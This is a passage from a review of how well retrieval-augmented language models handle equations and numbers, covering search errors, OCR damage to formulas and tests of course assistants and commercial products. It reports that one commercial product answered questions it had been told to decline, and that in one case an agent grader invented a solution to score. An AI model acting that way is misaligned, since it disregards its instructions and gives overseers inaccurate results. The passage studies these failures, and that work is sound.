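To check a dimension, a model has to find the limit in the rulebook, read the measurement from a drawing and compare the two. Sometimes it must first add or subtract two measurements.

A model that always answered "yes" would score 67% on this task, because Doris and colleagues made three drawings for each of 20 rules and two of the three comply. With the simple search, GPT-4o scored 68% and GPT-5 mini 63%, so there is little evidence that either could do the task under that condition. GPT-4o did improve with the whole rulebook, scoring 83%.

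Doris and colleagues describe 11 mistakes that GPT-4o still made on the basic version of these questions when it had the whole rulebook. Only one came from using the wrong rule. In five, the model miscalculated a length from a scale bar. In two, it used a single measurement where it needed the sum or difference of two. In another two, it misidentified the part that a measurement referred to. In the remaining one, it read 0.9 as 9 in a drawing. Almost all of these are value or arithmetic errors, which a better search of the rulebook couldn't prevent.

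A test with LLaVA-1.5 supports this. Doris and colleagues always included the right rule in the model's prompt, much like a supplied-formula test. The model's score for quoting rules rose from 0.11 to 0.70, but its accuracy on dimensions rose only from 41% to 48%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Page-image search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on dimensions from 63% to 77%. Accuracy reached 82% in another version, where a model first described the drawing in words and GPT-5 mini then reasoned for longer. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues suggest that measurements are easier to calculate with in a written list than in a picture.

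The performance questions involve charts, tables and simulation results. The page-image search did no better on these than the simple search, while the written descriptions raised the score from 12 to 15 out of 16. A difference of three questions is too small to establish an effect, especially since the researchers ran each version only once. But the result fits the errors on dimensions, where reading the drawing was a bigger problem than finding the rule.

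### Company reports with the page given and with the page to find

Many tests of financial calculation give the model the right page, so a question such as "What was net income in 2019?" is clear. The same question doesn't work for testing a search, because every company has a different answer. For *T2-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add details such as the company's name and the year to 23,088 such questions. The questions cover 7,318 extracts from company reports, each about a page long with both text and tables. Financial experts judged that 93% of the rewritten questions in a sample had a single answer, compared with 12% of the originals.

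An answer counts as right if it is within 1% of the reference, but the scoring ignores the sign and the position of the decimal point. In one example, the energy company Entergy's net revenue falls from $1,043.7 million to $886.2 million, a drop of 15.1%. Answers of "up 15.1%" and "1.51%" would both count as right. The scores therefore leave out some value errors, such as reading thousands as millions.

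The next table shows how often the search put the right page among its top three results, and how often two models then answered correctly.

| What the model received | Right page found | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| The right page | – | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Pages from an embedding search | 39.8% | 35.8% | 35.2% |
| Pages from an embedding and keyword search | 49.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% |
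| Pages from an embedding search with reranking | 33.0% | 30.5% | 29.2% |
| Pages resembling a made-up answer | 37.1% | 33.6% | 32.2% |
| Summaries of pages | 46.4% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Full pages, found through their summaries | 46.3% | 39.5% | 38.3% |

Even with the best search, Llama scored 32 points lower than when it was given the page. If it answers 72.7% of questions correctly when the search finds the page and 5.1% when it doesn't, it should get about 38.5% right overall, since the search found the page for 49.4% of questions. It actually got 40.9%, so missing pages can account for the whole drop.

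Searching through summaries found the right pages about as often as the best method did. But the model's accuracy was 22.2% when it answered from the summaries, which left out figures it needed, compared with 39.5% when it answered from the full pages.

In a method called HyDE, a model writes a hypothetical answer and the software searches for pages that resemble it. For financial questions, this answer contains invented figures, which can lead the search to the wrong page.

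With the right page in the prompt, the models still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Strich and colleagues examined 1,583 of these errors by hand and found that miscalculation was the largest category. Code execution helps here too. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) reports that running code reduced arithmetic errors from 208 to 25 on *FinQA*, one of the three older tests from which the questions came. A better retriever reduced data extraction errors by 34%, but errors on questions that needed several tables hardly changed (76 to 77).

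### Better searches and larger collections

The choice of search method makes a large difference. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) compared ten methods on the same questions, searching all 7,318 pages together.

| Search method | Right page among the top five |
|---|---|
| Made-up answer (HyDE) | 54.4% |
| Embeddings | 58.7% |
| Keywords | 64.4% |
| Embeddings and keywords | 69.5% |
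| Embeddings and keywords, then reranking | 81.6% |

Keyword search beat a strong commercial embedding model, probably because the names of financial measures and the years are written the same way in the question and on the page. Reranking improved Akarsu and colleagues' results the most, although it had made Strich and colleagues' results worse. Strich and colleagues used a small, general-purpose reranker, whereas Akarsu and colleagues used a recent commercial one whose maker had tested it on financial documents.

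Akarsu and colleagues didn't measure how many answers were right after reranking. If a model again answered 72.7% of questions correctly with the right page and 5.1% without it, finding the page 81.6% of the time would give an accuracy of about 60%. Having to find the page would then lower accuracy by 12 or 13 points instead of 32.

They tested answers with the unranked mixture of embeddings and keywords. GPT-5.4 got 34.6% right with the pages the search found and 40.3% when given the right page, a gap of only about 6 points. Both scores are surprisingly low, given that Llama 3.3 70B, a much older and weaker model, got 72.7% right when Strich and colleagues gave it the page. One likely reason is that the published prompt tells GPT-5.4 to provide just the number, which leaves no room to work through the calculation. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that finding the page has become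 easy.

Akarsu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 classify 100 failed searches, and it attributed 73 of them to table structure. For example, "net income" may be at the start of a row and "2019" at the top of a column, so no single phrase on the page matches "net income in 2019".

Searches also get worse as the collection grows, because there are more similar pages to confuse. Strich and colleagues measured this with a score that gives 1 point if the right page comes first, a half if it comes second, a third if it comes third and nothing otherwise. The average was below 0.5 once collections reached about 3,000 pages. The search could still have put the right page in the top three more than half the time, since second and third places earn less than a full point, although Strich and colleagues interpret the score as finding the page only half the time. A large company's archive could easily contain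 many times more pages than the collections they tested.

In another respect, the test may be harder than real use. One question asks about Microchip Technology, but the published page with the answer uses only "the Company", so a keyword search for "Microchip" can't find it. Software that indexes real reports would normally have a record of each page's company and year, and could add both to the text before searching.

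### The right sentence from the wrong year

The Microchip page shows how a search can lead to a plausible wrong number. It covers restricted stock units, which are shares a company promises to employees and hands over later. For years ending in March, the page lists the value of the units handed over as $229.3 million in 2019, $146.0 million in 2018 and $166.1 million in 2017.

Suppose someone asks how much this value changed from 2018 to 2019. Companies usually repeat such a sentence every year, dropping the oldest figure and adding a new one at the front, so the 2018 report would contain nearly the same sentence, but starting with $146.0 million and $166.1 million. The next table shows what happens if the model compares the wrong two figures.

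| What the model uses | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 report, first and second figures | 229.3 ÷ 146.0 | up 57% |
| The 2019 report, first and third figures | 229.3 ÷ 166.1 | up 38% |
| The 2018 report, first and second figures | 146.0 ÷ 166.1 | down 12% |

Only the first answer is right. The other two contain value errors, although the formula and the arithmetic are correct and every figure comes from a genuine report. These errors are hard to notice because all three answers are believable. All three would also pass a check that the figures appear in the retrieved document.

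If the question had asked only for the 2018 value, either report would have given the right answer. This kind of overlap may be one reason Llama's accuracy was slightly higher than the estimate of 38.5%.

The same confusion appears in other tests. In a manual review of errors, *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) describes models that found the right table but read the wrong row, or found a paragraph about the right company but got the period wrong. In *AfriEconQA*, Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5, on World Bank reports about African economies. These reports often give past results, current estimates and forecasts of the same measure close together, so a model can easily report a forecast as a past result. The best score with retrieval was 0.594 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answer. Without documents, the models scored between 0.22 and 0.36.

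One remedy is to label every chunk with its date or version and discard those that don't match the question. *TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for mobile-network specifications, which the standards body reissues in numbered releases. If a question mentions Release 17, the software drops chunks from other releases. On 41 questions from experts, this step raised the share of reference facts that appeared in the answers from 79% to 82%. Ghosh and colleagues don't report results for numerical questions separately, so it isn't clear how many wrong numbers the labels prevented.

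A model can also retrieve the wrong figures if it misinterprets a database's labels. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), one question was about a company's revenue for the financial year ending in March 2023. The model requested the data labelled 2023, but the database labels financial years by the calendar year in which they start, so it returned the figures for the following year. The model had interpreted the question correctly, but the database's documentation didn't explain the labels clearly. According to *FinRetrieval*, better documentation could address nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors.

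## Equations damaged before they can be retrieved

Software has to turn each document into plain text before a system can search it, unless the system searches images of pages, as MCERF did with the racing rulebook. A PDF usually stores the position of each character but not that a small raised 2 is an exponent, and a scan is only a picture. Optical character recognition (OCR) identifies the characters in an image. Newer OCR systems also try to rebuild tables, formulas and the order of paragraphs, and many write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that can express an equation as a single line of text.

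A reader can usually guess a misprinted word from the words around it, but a misprinted symbol in an equation is much harder to guess. The next table shows three invented examples of typical damage to formulas from earlier sections. The first two rows give the pressure coefficient on a wedge at 10° to a Mach 5 flow, and the third gives the 60-year-old man's kidney filtration rate, calculated with the 2021 equation.

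| Damage | Printed | After conversion | Correct result | Damaged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exponent drops to the line | 2 sin²θ | 2 sin 2θ | 0.060 | 0.684 |
| The fraction bar disappears | 2θ ÷ √(M² − 1) | 2θ √(M² − 1) | 0.071 | 1.71 |
| An exponent loses its minus sign | (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 | (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^1.200 | 69 | 138 |

The first error is the hardest to notice because 2 sin 2θ is a valid expression. At about 63° it equals 2 sin²θ, so a spot check on a steep surface could miss the mistake.

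Current systems make errors of this kind. In an insurance formula from *PureDocBench*, a benchmark introduced in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a small t beside the letter V marks the reserve, the money an insurer should hold, at time t. The OCR model Nanonets-OCR2 turned the small t into division by t. If the reserve after ten years should be $40,000, a language model using the converted formula would report $4,000. Another system read the thickness labels "δ3–δ50" as "53-550", and in a third error, a minus sign was added to an exponential that had none.

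### Errors added on purpose

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, measured how such damage affects retrieval and answers. Their benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,561 pages from textbooks, laws, manuals, company reports and other documents. The researchers corrected the text of the pages by hand to get a perfect conversion for comparison. GPT-4o wrote the 8,498 questions, of which 1,267 depend on a formula.

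The next table gives the results for the formula questions, averaged over two retrievers and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B. The first column of scores shows how much of the necessary passage appeared, in order, in the retrieved text. The other two show how much the answer's wording overlapped with that of the reference answer. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Source of the text | Passage retrieved | Answer when given the right page | Answer after a search |
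|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by hand | 74.8 | 34.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.7 | 31.8 | 26.1 |
| Marker | 55.4 | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| MinerU | 51.1 | 28.6 | 23.0 |
| GOT | 48.7 | 24.1 | 20.1 |
| Nougat | 44.2 | 22.9 | 19.4 |

OCR reduced the retrieval score for formulas by 20–41%, but the score for final answers by only 7–31%. On questions about plain text, the final-answer score fell by a similar 8–26%. Part of the larger drop in retrieval may come from the scoring, which compared each passage with the hand-corrected LaTeX, so a system that wrote the same formula with different commands would score lower even if the content was intact.

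The models averaged only 34 on the formula questions even when given the right page with perfect text, so better OCR could have corrected only a small part of the failures. Bad text would probably lower newer models' scores more, though, because they would get more right with good text.

The "formula" label is also applied loosely. One published example asks for a P value, a measure of statistical significance, from an experiment on cancer cells, rather than an equation. The right answer is 0.000003. GOT converted part of the paper into a long run of zeros, and the language model replied that it couldn't answer. Qwen2.5-VL transcribed the value correctly, but the search returned a different page, and the language model gave that page's P value, 0.000000002.

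Zhang and colleagues then added two kinds of errors, at three levels of severity. To produce recognition errors, they distorted the page images with blur, shadows, creases, specks and small rotations, and ran three OCR systems on the results. One person adjusted the distortions until another, who didn't know which pages had been changed, could no longer tell the distorted pages from naturally worn ones. To produce formatting differences, they changed the correct text without changing its meaning. In formulas, they replaced symbols with equivalent ones or moved a formula from the middle of a sentence to its own line, or the reverse.

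Severe recognition errors cut retrieval and answer scores by nearly half for most retrievers and models. Scores fell at least as much with the embedding search as with the keyword search. They fell more on questions about formulas, tables and charts than on questions about plain text, although Zhang and colleagues don't separate formulas from tables and charts in this comparison.

Formatting differences did much less harm and hardly affected plain text. On formulas, tables and charts, they lowered the embedding search's score by up to 12.7% and Llama's answers by up to 9.1%. A larger model, Qwen2-72B, lost about 7%. A stronger model would plausibly cope better with unusual formatting, since all the information is still there. But it can't recover a lost exponent from the text alone unless it already knows the formula, in which case it had less need to retrieve it.

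Searching page images avoids converting them to text, but it didn't help with formulas in this test. An image-based system scored 32.0 on formulas, compared with 34.5 for the same answering model using Qwen2.5-VL's text and 41.8 using perfect text.

### Every character right and the answer wrong

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) uses a contract to show how OCR can copy every character of a text and still lose its meaning. The contract sets a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 for each day of delay. The earlier terms, 90 days and $5,000, are crossed out but still legible. The OCR system copied both sets of terms and omitted the strikethrough, producing "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model treated the duplicate terms as drafting errors in the contract and failed to identify which were in force.

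If the goods arrived on day 100, the supplier would owe 40 × $2,000, or $80,000. A model that picked the crossed-out terms would calculate 10 × $5,000, or $50,000. The conversion would still get a perfect score based on characters.

Sun and colleagues built the InduOCRBench benchmark from 570 documents, mostly of kinds that cause trouble in business systems. They ran ten OCR systems on them and kept the rest of the pipeline the same, with GPT-5 writing the answers and a model judge grading them. The next table gives average scores for some document types.

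| Document type | Recognition score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Formatting that carries meaning | 82.9 | 52.8 |
| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |

Documents with watermarks and those with meaningful formatting had almost the same recognition score, but their answer scores were 37 points apart. A watermark may garble some words, but the model can often work them out from the rest of the sentence. If a contract has a crossed-out number and the conversion drops the strikethrough, the model has no way to tell that the number was crossed out.

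The answer scores seem to be relative to the results with perfect text. Sun and colleagues score perfect text at 100% for every document type, but elsewhere they report that an average of 89.8% of answers were correct with perfect text and 73.5% with OCR text.

The gap for meaningful formatting also partly results from how the questions were written. People wrote the formatting questions by hand to ask about underlined, bold or red text, and OCR tends to lose that formatting. GPT-5 wrote the questions for the other document types. The test therefore proves that a serious failure can occur despite a high recognition score, but not that such failures are common in ordinary use.

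On very wide pages, the OCR system PaddleOCR-VL lowered the share of evidence retrieved by 22 points and answer accuracy by 20, so most of the harm probably came from missing passages. On documents with meaningful formatting, it lowered retrieval by only 11 points but accuracy by 41, because the retriever often found the right passage with the answer missing from it.

A damaged equation would probably fail in the second way. The heading and surrounding sentences would still match the question, so the retriever would return the page, and the model would receive the wrong formula from a trusted source. This is a guess, because Sun and colleagues don't report answers to formula questions separately. They do report that formula recognition was much worse on these documents than on *OmniDocBench*, an older, widely used benchmark. HunyuanOCR's formula score fell from 94.7 to 65.6, and PaddleOCR-VL's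 from 91.2 to 74.6.

Giving GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of their text lowered its accuracy from 73.5% to 52.9%. Images helped only where the formatting carried meaning, raising accuracy from 40.3% to 51.6%.

### How well current systems read formulas

PureDocBench tests 58 systems released up to September 2026. Language models wrote its 1,475 pages as web pages, so the researchers could take the correct text from the source code. Each page comes in three versions. The clean version is a sharp image. For the digital version, software added faults such as faded ink, heavy compression and uneven lighting. For the real version, the researchers photographed a print, a photocopy or a screen, or compressed a screenshot as a social media app would.

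The next table gives the formula scores of selected systems, out of 100.

| System | Clean | Digital | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 82.3 | 76.1 | 64.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 80.2 | 78.5 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78.3 | 78.9 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.9 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0 | 72.8 | 62.3 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 65.1 | 61.8 | 52.7 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 53.9 | 51.8 | 43.9 |

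TeleOCR, a specialist system, read formulas best on clean pages but lost nearly 18 points on real ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model, lost only 2 points. Someone converting old scanned reports would therefore choose a different system from someone converting new PDFs. Some of the loss on real pages was unavoidable, since two reviewers found 83 of the 1,475 images too hard to read.

The scoring software draws the system's formula and the correct one, then matches the characters in the two pictures, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of the formulas are right. This is fairer than comparing LaTeX, because different LaTeX code can produce the same formula. But a long formula with one missing minus sign would still score close to 100, while a skipped formula would score zero. The benchmark doesn't report how many formulas were right in every character, which is the figure that matters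 most for a calculation.

Small errors in ordinary numbers are just as hard to detect from a score. On a clean page, GLM-OCR changed the total on a shipping document from $426,370 to $420,370. One wrong digit hardly affects the page's score, and the wrong total looks plausible because it is only 1.4% too low. GLM-OCR copied the same amount correctly where the document spelled it out in words, so comparing the two would have caught the error.

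Some errors also appear in one version of a page but not in others. Gemini-3.1-Pro read a growth rate of +11% as 112% on the digital version of a page, but correctly on the clean and real versions. Converting a page twice, with different systems or settings, and checking every disagreement by hand might catch many such errors. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* doesn't test this, and cautions that its scores don't establish how well a system would answer questions from the converted text.

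Another option is to have a model compare each converted formula with its image. In *DOCR-Inspector*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this and tested it on 192 equations, 130 of them damaged. It scored 85.4 at separating good conversions from bad ones, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.2. If the measure counts damaged equations as the cases to find, a checker that called every equation damaged would score 81, which is higher than Gemini's score and not far below the trained model's.

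### 4,560 problems from one textbook

The hypersonic benchmark TPS-CalcBench provides a rare record of what software extracts from an equation-heavy textbook. To find calculation problems in Anderson's book, Zheng and colleagues used software to collect every passage that contained words such as "calculate", numbers with units, or references to equations. A language model then searched for problems the rules had missed. The two steps produced 4,560 candidates, of which Zheng and colleagues estimate about three-quarters were false positives.

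Removing duplicates and repairing garbled characters left about 2,200 candidate problems. Automatic checks and human reviewers reduced these to 1,160, and a final round of review and repair left 420. Zheng and colleagues attribute about 44% of the rejects to ordinary discussion that the software mistook for a problem, 24% to fragments of figures, and 20% to misread equation references. For example, the software read "Eq. (6-85)" as two values given in the problem, 6 and 85. In another kind of error, the Greek letter β became a 3.

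The 20% is probably a share of only some of the candidates rejected after the first step, so the number of misread references is uncertain. It can't be a share of all 4,140 removed candidates, because the first step removed about 2,360 of them, mostly as duplicates, which leaves too few for the three categories to make up 88% of the total.

These mistakes can create value errors before anyone asks a question. A model that receives "6, 85" as the given values may calculate with them correctly and still give a nonsensical answer. Zheng and colleagues also report that the models ranked differently on an earlier, less thoroughly checked set of 810 problems.

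The researchers could discard a damaged problem because they needed only a few hundred good ones, but a damaged equation in a knowledge base may be the only one that fits an engineer's case. A collection curated by hand, like RAG-EQ's, can avoid most of this damage, but few companies will check every equation in their archives.

### Finding an equation among similar ones

Even an undamaged equation can be hard to use if the software splits the text in the wrong place. The linearized pressure rule, 2θ ÷ √(M² − 1), needs θ in radians. If the note about units ends up in another chunk and the model enters 10 for an angle of 10°, it gets 4.08 instead of 0.071 for M = 5.

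Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by cutting only at natural breaks, such as the end of a paragraph or formula. But with a limit of 256 tokens per chunk, a formula and its list of variables can still end up in different chunks. Having a language model choose the cuts instead hardly changed the average loss from OCR, which was 16.2 points with one method and 16.7 with the other. Neither InduOCRBench nor OHRBench measures how often a formula is separated from its definitions, or how many wrong answers result.

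Equations are harder to search for because they contain few ordinary words. Someone might ask for "the pressure on a wedge at Mach 10", which shares no symbols with 2 sin²θ. The retriever has to rely on the text around the equation, and splitting the document in the wrong place can separate the two. In OHRBench, Zhang and colleagues found that even with error-free text, the retrieval score was 74.8 for questions about formulas and 81.2 for questions about plain text.

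Inconsistent notation adds to the difficulty. In aerodynamics, β can mean the angle of a shock wave or the quantity √(M² − 1), and authors use different letters for the same angle. The formatting test in OHRBench suggests that such differences affect retrieval, since embedding search got worse when the formatting changed but the content stayed the same.

In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers on mathematical problems whose solutions share ideas but not necessarily words or symbols. They chose 1,000 queries from 283,000 solved problems, and the retrievers ranked 150 candidates for each query. A language model compared the candidates in pairs to decide which were most relevant. Unlike the *MathNet* test, this one gives partial credit for useful matches.

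Embedding models trained for reasoning did best, followed by general-purpose ones. Both did far better than keyword search and older systems designed for mathematics. But all of them had trouble with algebra and calculus, where most of the meaning is in the symbols. Georgiev and colleagues also found that weaker retrievers relied too much on formulas without capturing the formulas' meaning.

The test used problems with complete solutions, which contain much more text than a handbook entry, and it didn't include OCR errors. Searching for a bare equation in a scanned report is probably harder. Adding a plain description to each equation, with its name, variables and units, should make the equation easier to find. But someone has to check the equation against the page before writing the description. If a language model writes the description from the converted text, it may describe 2 sin 2θ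 as the Newtonian pressure rule, and the search will then return the damaged formula more reliably.

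## Engineering course assistants and commercial retrieval products

A university course is one of the easier settings for retrieval because the instructor chooses the textbook, the collection is small, and exam questions come from the same material. Companies also sell products that retrieve from any set of documents. People act on the answers these systems give, so it also matters whether a system declines to answer when its documents lack the information, and whether users notice its mistakes.

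### Concept questions in biomechanics

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Build AI Assistants using Large Language Models and Agents*, describe an assistant for an undergraduate course on the forces acting on muscles, bones and joints. They tested retrieval on 100 conceptual true-or-false questions. For each question, the software added ten passages from the course textbook to the prompt.

One true-or-false question is whether quasi-static equilibrium, the assumption that forces stay balanced, is reasonable for running. The correct answer is false, because a runner's body keeps speeding up and slowing down. Without retrieval, a model answered "true" when the prompt called the text "a question" and "false" when the prompt called it "a biomechanics question". Yan and colleagues therefore asked each question three times and counted a result as stable if all three answers matched.

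Yan's master's thesis from the same project, *Build AI Assistants to Enhance the Engineering Education of Biomechanics*, reports that retrieval raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 68% to 91%. Its stability rose from 85–88%, depending on the prompt, to 97%.

Guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. If the model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 68% means it answered about 36 of the 100 questions correctly without guessing, and 91% means about 82. The gain is too large to be luck. But a stable answer can still be wrong. With 91% accuracy and 97% stability, the model must have given the same wrong answer three times on at least six questions.

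The test was also close to an open-book exam on the textbook's own statements. According to the thesis, the questions came from course materials such as lecture slides, and the knowledge base contained lecture notes and the textbook. Some retrieved passages may therefore have stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question.

### Calculations without a test of retrieval

Yan and colleagues used a different system for 30 calculation problems, most of which need a diagram. It has three agents, each a language model. The Manager turns the text and picture into a written problem. The Solver plans the solution, writes Python code and runs it. The Reviewer compares the result with a reference answer and grades it. The system got 82% right with GPT-4o in all three roles and 69% with Gemma 3 27B.

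Yan and colleagues never tried retrieval alone on these problems, so their study can't show what it does for calculations. They also compared the agents with a single model on only one problem, so even the benefit of the agents is uncertain. (The clinical tests measured the effect of running code much more carefully.)

The accuracy figures may be too high as well. The agents share a record that includes the reference answer, and neither the paper nor the thesis makes clear whether the Solver could read it. In one transcript in the thesis, the Reviewer received no solution to grade, so it worked through a hypothetical one based on the reference answer.

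Another transcript shows an error that neither a textbook nor a computer would have prevented. A 75 kg man, 2 m tall, stands on one foot with an arm stretched out. The problem is to find his horizontal centre of gravity and the mass of a ball that would balance him. Gemma chose the right formula, the average position of the body parts weighted by mass. But it seems to have used heights from the diagram as horizontal positions, which put the man's head 1.87 m to the side of his foot. It also counted the head and trunk twice. The program ran without errors and put his centre of gravity 1.32 m from the foot, from which Gemma calculated a mass of −95.19 kg for the ball.

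Gemma's response said that a negative mass is impossible, then suggested that the intended answer might be 95.19 kg, whereas the reference answer is 15.58 kg. The Reviewer's score for these results was 42 out of 100 in the main results but 65 in the transcript, which casts doubt on the grading.

### Two tests that did isolate retrieval

Han, Yang and Kang (2026), in *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization Using an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach*, ran the comparison that the biomechanics study lacks. Their assistant helps engineers design electric motors. They wrote 90 questions from a reference book on motors and had four models answer them with and without passages from that book. Thirty questions needed a calculation, 30 asked for a number from a particular worked example, and 30 were about definitions.

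GPT-oss 20B, the model they chose for their system, improved from 43% to 77% on the calculations, or from 13 right answers to 23. One question asks for the winding factor of a motor with three phases, four poles and 36 slots. This factor measures how much voltage remains when the coils are spread over several slots. There are three slots per pole and phase, at 20 electrical degrees apart, so the factor is

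sin 30° ÷ (3 × sin 10°) = 0.96

Without the book, GPT-oss answered 0.18. With it, the model answered 0.96.

In another question, the model has to use "the textbook definition" to calculate an index of how unevenly a motor with 12 slots and 10 poles turns. In the book, this index is the lowest common multiple of the two numbers, 60, divided by the number of poles, which gives 6. Without the book, the model answered 30. Part of the gain on calculations may therefore come from learning this book's conventions.

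Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, gained little on the calculations. Han and colleagues attribute this to multi-step arithmetic that the model couldn't do, though they didn't sort the errors by type. Their explanation would fit the limit described in the first section.

The questions about worked examples tested only lookup. Without the book, the four models got 0–13% right, since nobody can derive the voltage an author chose for an example. With the book, they got 43–70% right, so even the best model missed 30% of numbers that were printed in the collection. Han and colleagues don't say how many of these misses came from the search and how many from the model.

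Retrieval also made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse on definitions, because the model kept to a narrow passage and left out points it would otherwise have included.

The results for calculus exams are less encouraging. Dakshit and Sinha Roy (2025), in *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus*, tested Gemma 3, a small open model, on real university exams, with and without passages from a textbook and course notes. A mathematics lecturer graded the answers with the marking scheme used for students.

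| Exam | Student average | No retrieval | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus I | 88.8% | 62.9% | 70.0% |
| Calculus II | 89.6% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Calculus III | 80.3% | 74.0% | 52.0% |

Retrieval seems to have improved performance on the two easier exams but made it much worse on the hardest. Dakshit and Sinha Roy suggest that poorly matched passages distracted the model, much as unsuitable worked solutions did in the olympiad tests.

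The two gains are doubtful, however. For Calculus II, the paper also gives the score without retrieval as 49 out of 60, or 81.7%, the same as with retrieval. For Calculus I, it gives 44 out of 70 in one place but reports that five repeat runs all earned 59. If those runs were also marked out of 70, the model scored 84% without retrieval, and retrieval lowered its score. The 22-point fall on Calculus III is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one exam.

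### ARIA and MARK

In *ARIA*, Luo, Roy Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for a Johns Hopkins course on statics and the strength of materials. They took particular care over converting equations, and the assistant combines three programs with different strengths. On six slides about twisted shafts, the first program preserved the layout but left a placeholder for every formula. The second turned all eight formulas into LaTeX but recovered only fragments of the text. The third described the diagrams well but put the formulas into words.

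Luo and colleagues measured the benefit by counting extracted characters. ARIA extracted 20,760 characters, which they describe as complete capture of the information. That number is the sum of the counts for the other three programs (3,924, 4,268 and 12,568), so any sentence that two programs extracted is counted twice. The count also doesn't measure whether the formulas were right.

They then compared ARIA, which uses GPT-4, with ChatGPT-5 on 20 questions from course assignments. Experts gave each answer a yes or no on six criteria, including mathematical correctness, clarity of the steps and whether it taught the method instead of just giving the result. ARIA received a yes in 113 of 120 judgments (94.2%) and ChatGPT-5 in 110 of 120 (91.7%).

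Only one criterion, mathematical correctness, directly concerns equations and numbers, so the comparison mostly measures general answer quality. ChatGPT-5 did better on that criterion, while ARIA did better on explanation and teaching, which it was prompted to provide. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two systems use different models and Luo and colleagues didn't test ARIA without its documents. ARIA's documents included 58 questions and answers from the course's assignments, so it may have had solutions to some of the test questions.

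Lian (2025), in *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge*, describes how students in a fluid mechanics course used the assistant MARK in autumn 2023. Lian, who works for EduQuery AI, reports no figures for equations, general accuracy or user satisfaction. Students often asked about exam dates and deadlines. They also sent requests such as "How to solve Homework 5.6", and MARK replied with complete solutions. Lian says few students adopted it.

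In MARK, an instructor can correct an answer, and the correction goes straight into the knowledge base for the next student who asks. This could help with wrong formulas, but Lian doesn't report how often instructors made corrections or whether the corrections prevented repeated mistakes.

MARK's prompt is also looser than Lian describes. Lian says it keeps the model strictly to the retrieved text, but the published version has the instruction to "politely decline if a question is outside your knowledge", which leaves the model free to use an equation it remembers.

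### Questions the documents can't answer

ARIA has a filter that looks for course vocabulary, such as units and the names of forces. It declined 58 of 60 questions on other subjects, from thermodynamics to cooking. But a topic filter would let through a question that is on the right subject but has no answer in the documents, such as an engineer's request for a heat-transfer coefficient that the handbook leaves out.

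*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested this situation in August 2026 with three commercial products, one each from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai.

The test used 1,000 short questions about general facts, not equations, and each product answered every question three times. For each question, do Rosario and colleagues collected one web page, and they gave all three products the same pages. They later found that 18 of the pages didn't contain the answer, and kept them to test whether a product would decline to answer.

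A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and declining scored 0. If a system's probability of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is above 80%. This removes the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticized in ordinary benchmarks. The products were not given the scoring rule, so the results reflect their usual behaviour.

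Any answer to the 18 questions without evidence lost 4 points, even if it was correct, because it had to come from the model's memory or a guess.

| System | Right | Declined | Right when it answered | Answered without evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
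| GPT-5.4, no documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | – | −1.933 |

Retrieval made by far the largest difference, cutting wrong answers from about 55% to 2–3%. The three products were similarly accurate when they answered, but Google's almost never declined. It answered 53 of the 54 attempts at questions without evidence, although it was instructed to decline them.

Google's product was right in 33 of those 53 answers, so 38% were wrong, compared with about 2% of its answers to the other questions. The questions covered public facts that a model might remember. Inventions should be more common with private documents, such as contracts, according to do Rosario and colleagues, but they didn't test any. A coefficient from an unpublished engineering report would probably be just as hard for a model to remember.

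The gap between Google's product and the other two is much too large to be chance, even with only 18 questions, but OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai differ by just one question, which is too small a gap to show that either is better.

The authors disclose a commercial interest, and they published their logs. Three models graded the answers without being told which product wrote them, and CustomGPT.ai came last of the three products on the main score. It was the only product that wasn't instructed to decline to answer, because its software doesn't accept such an instruction with each question.

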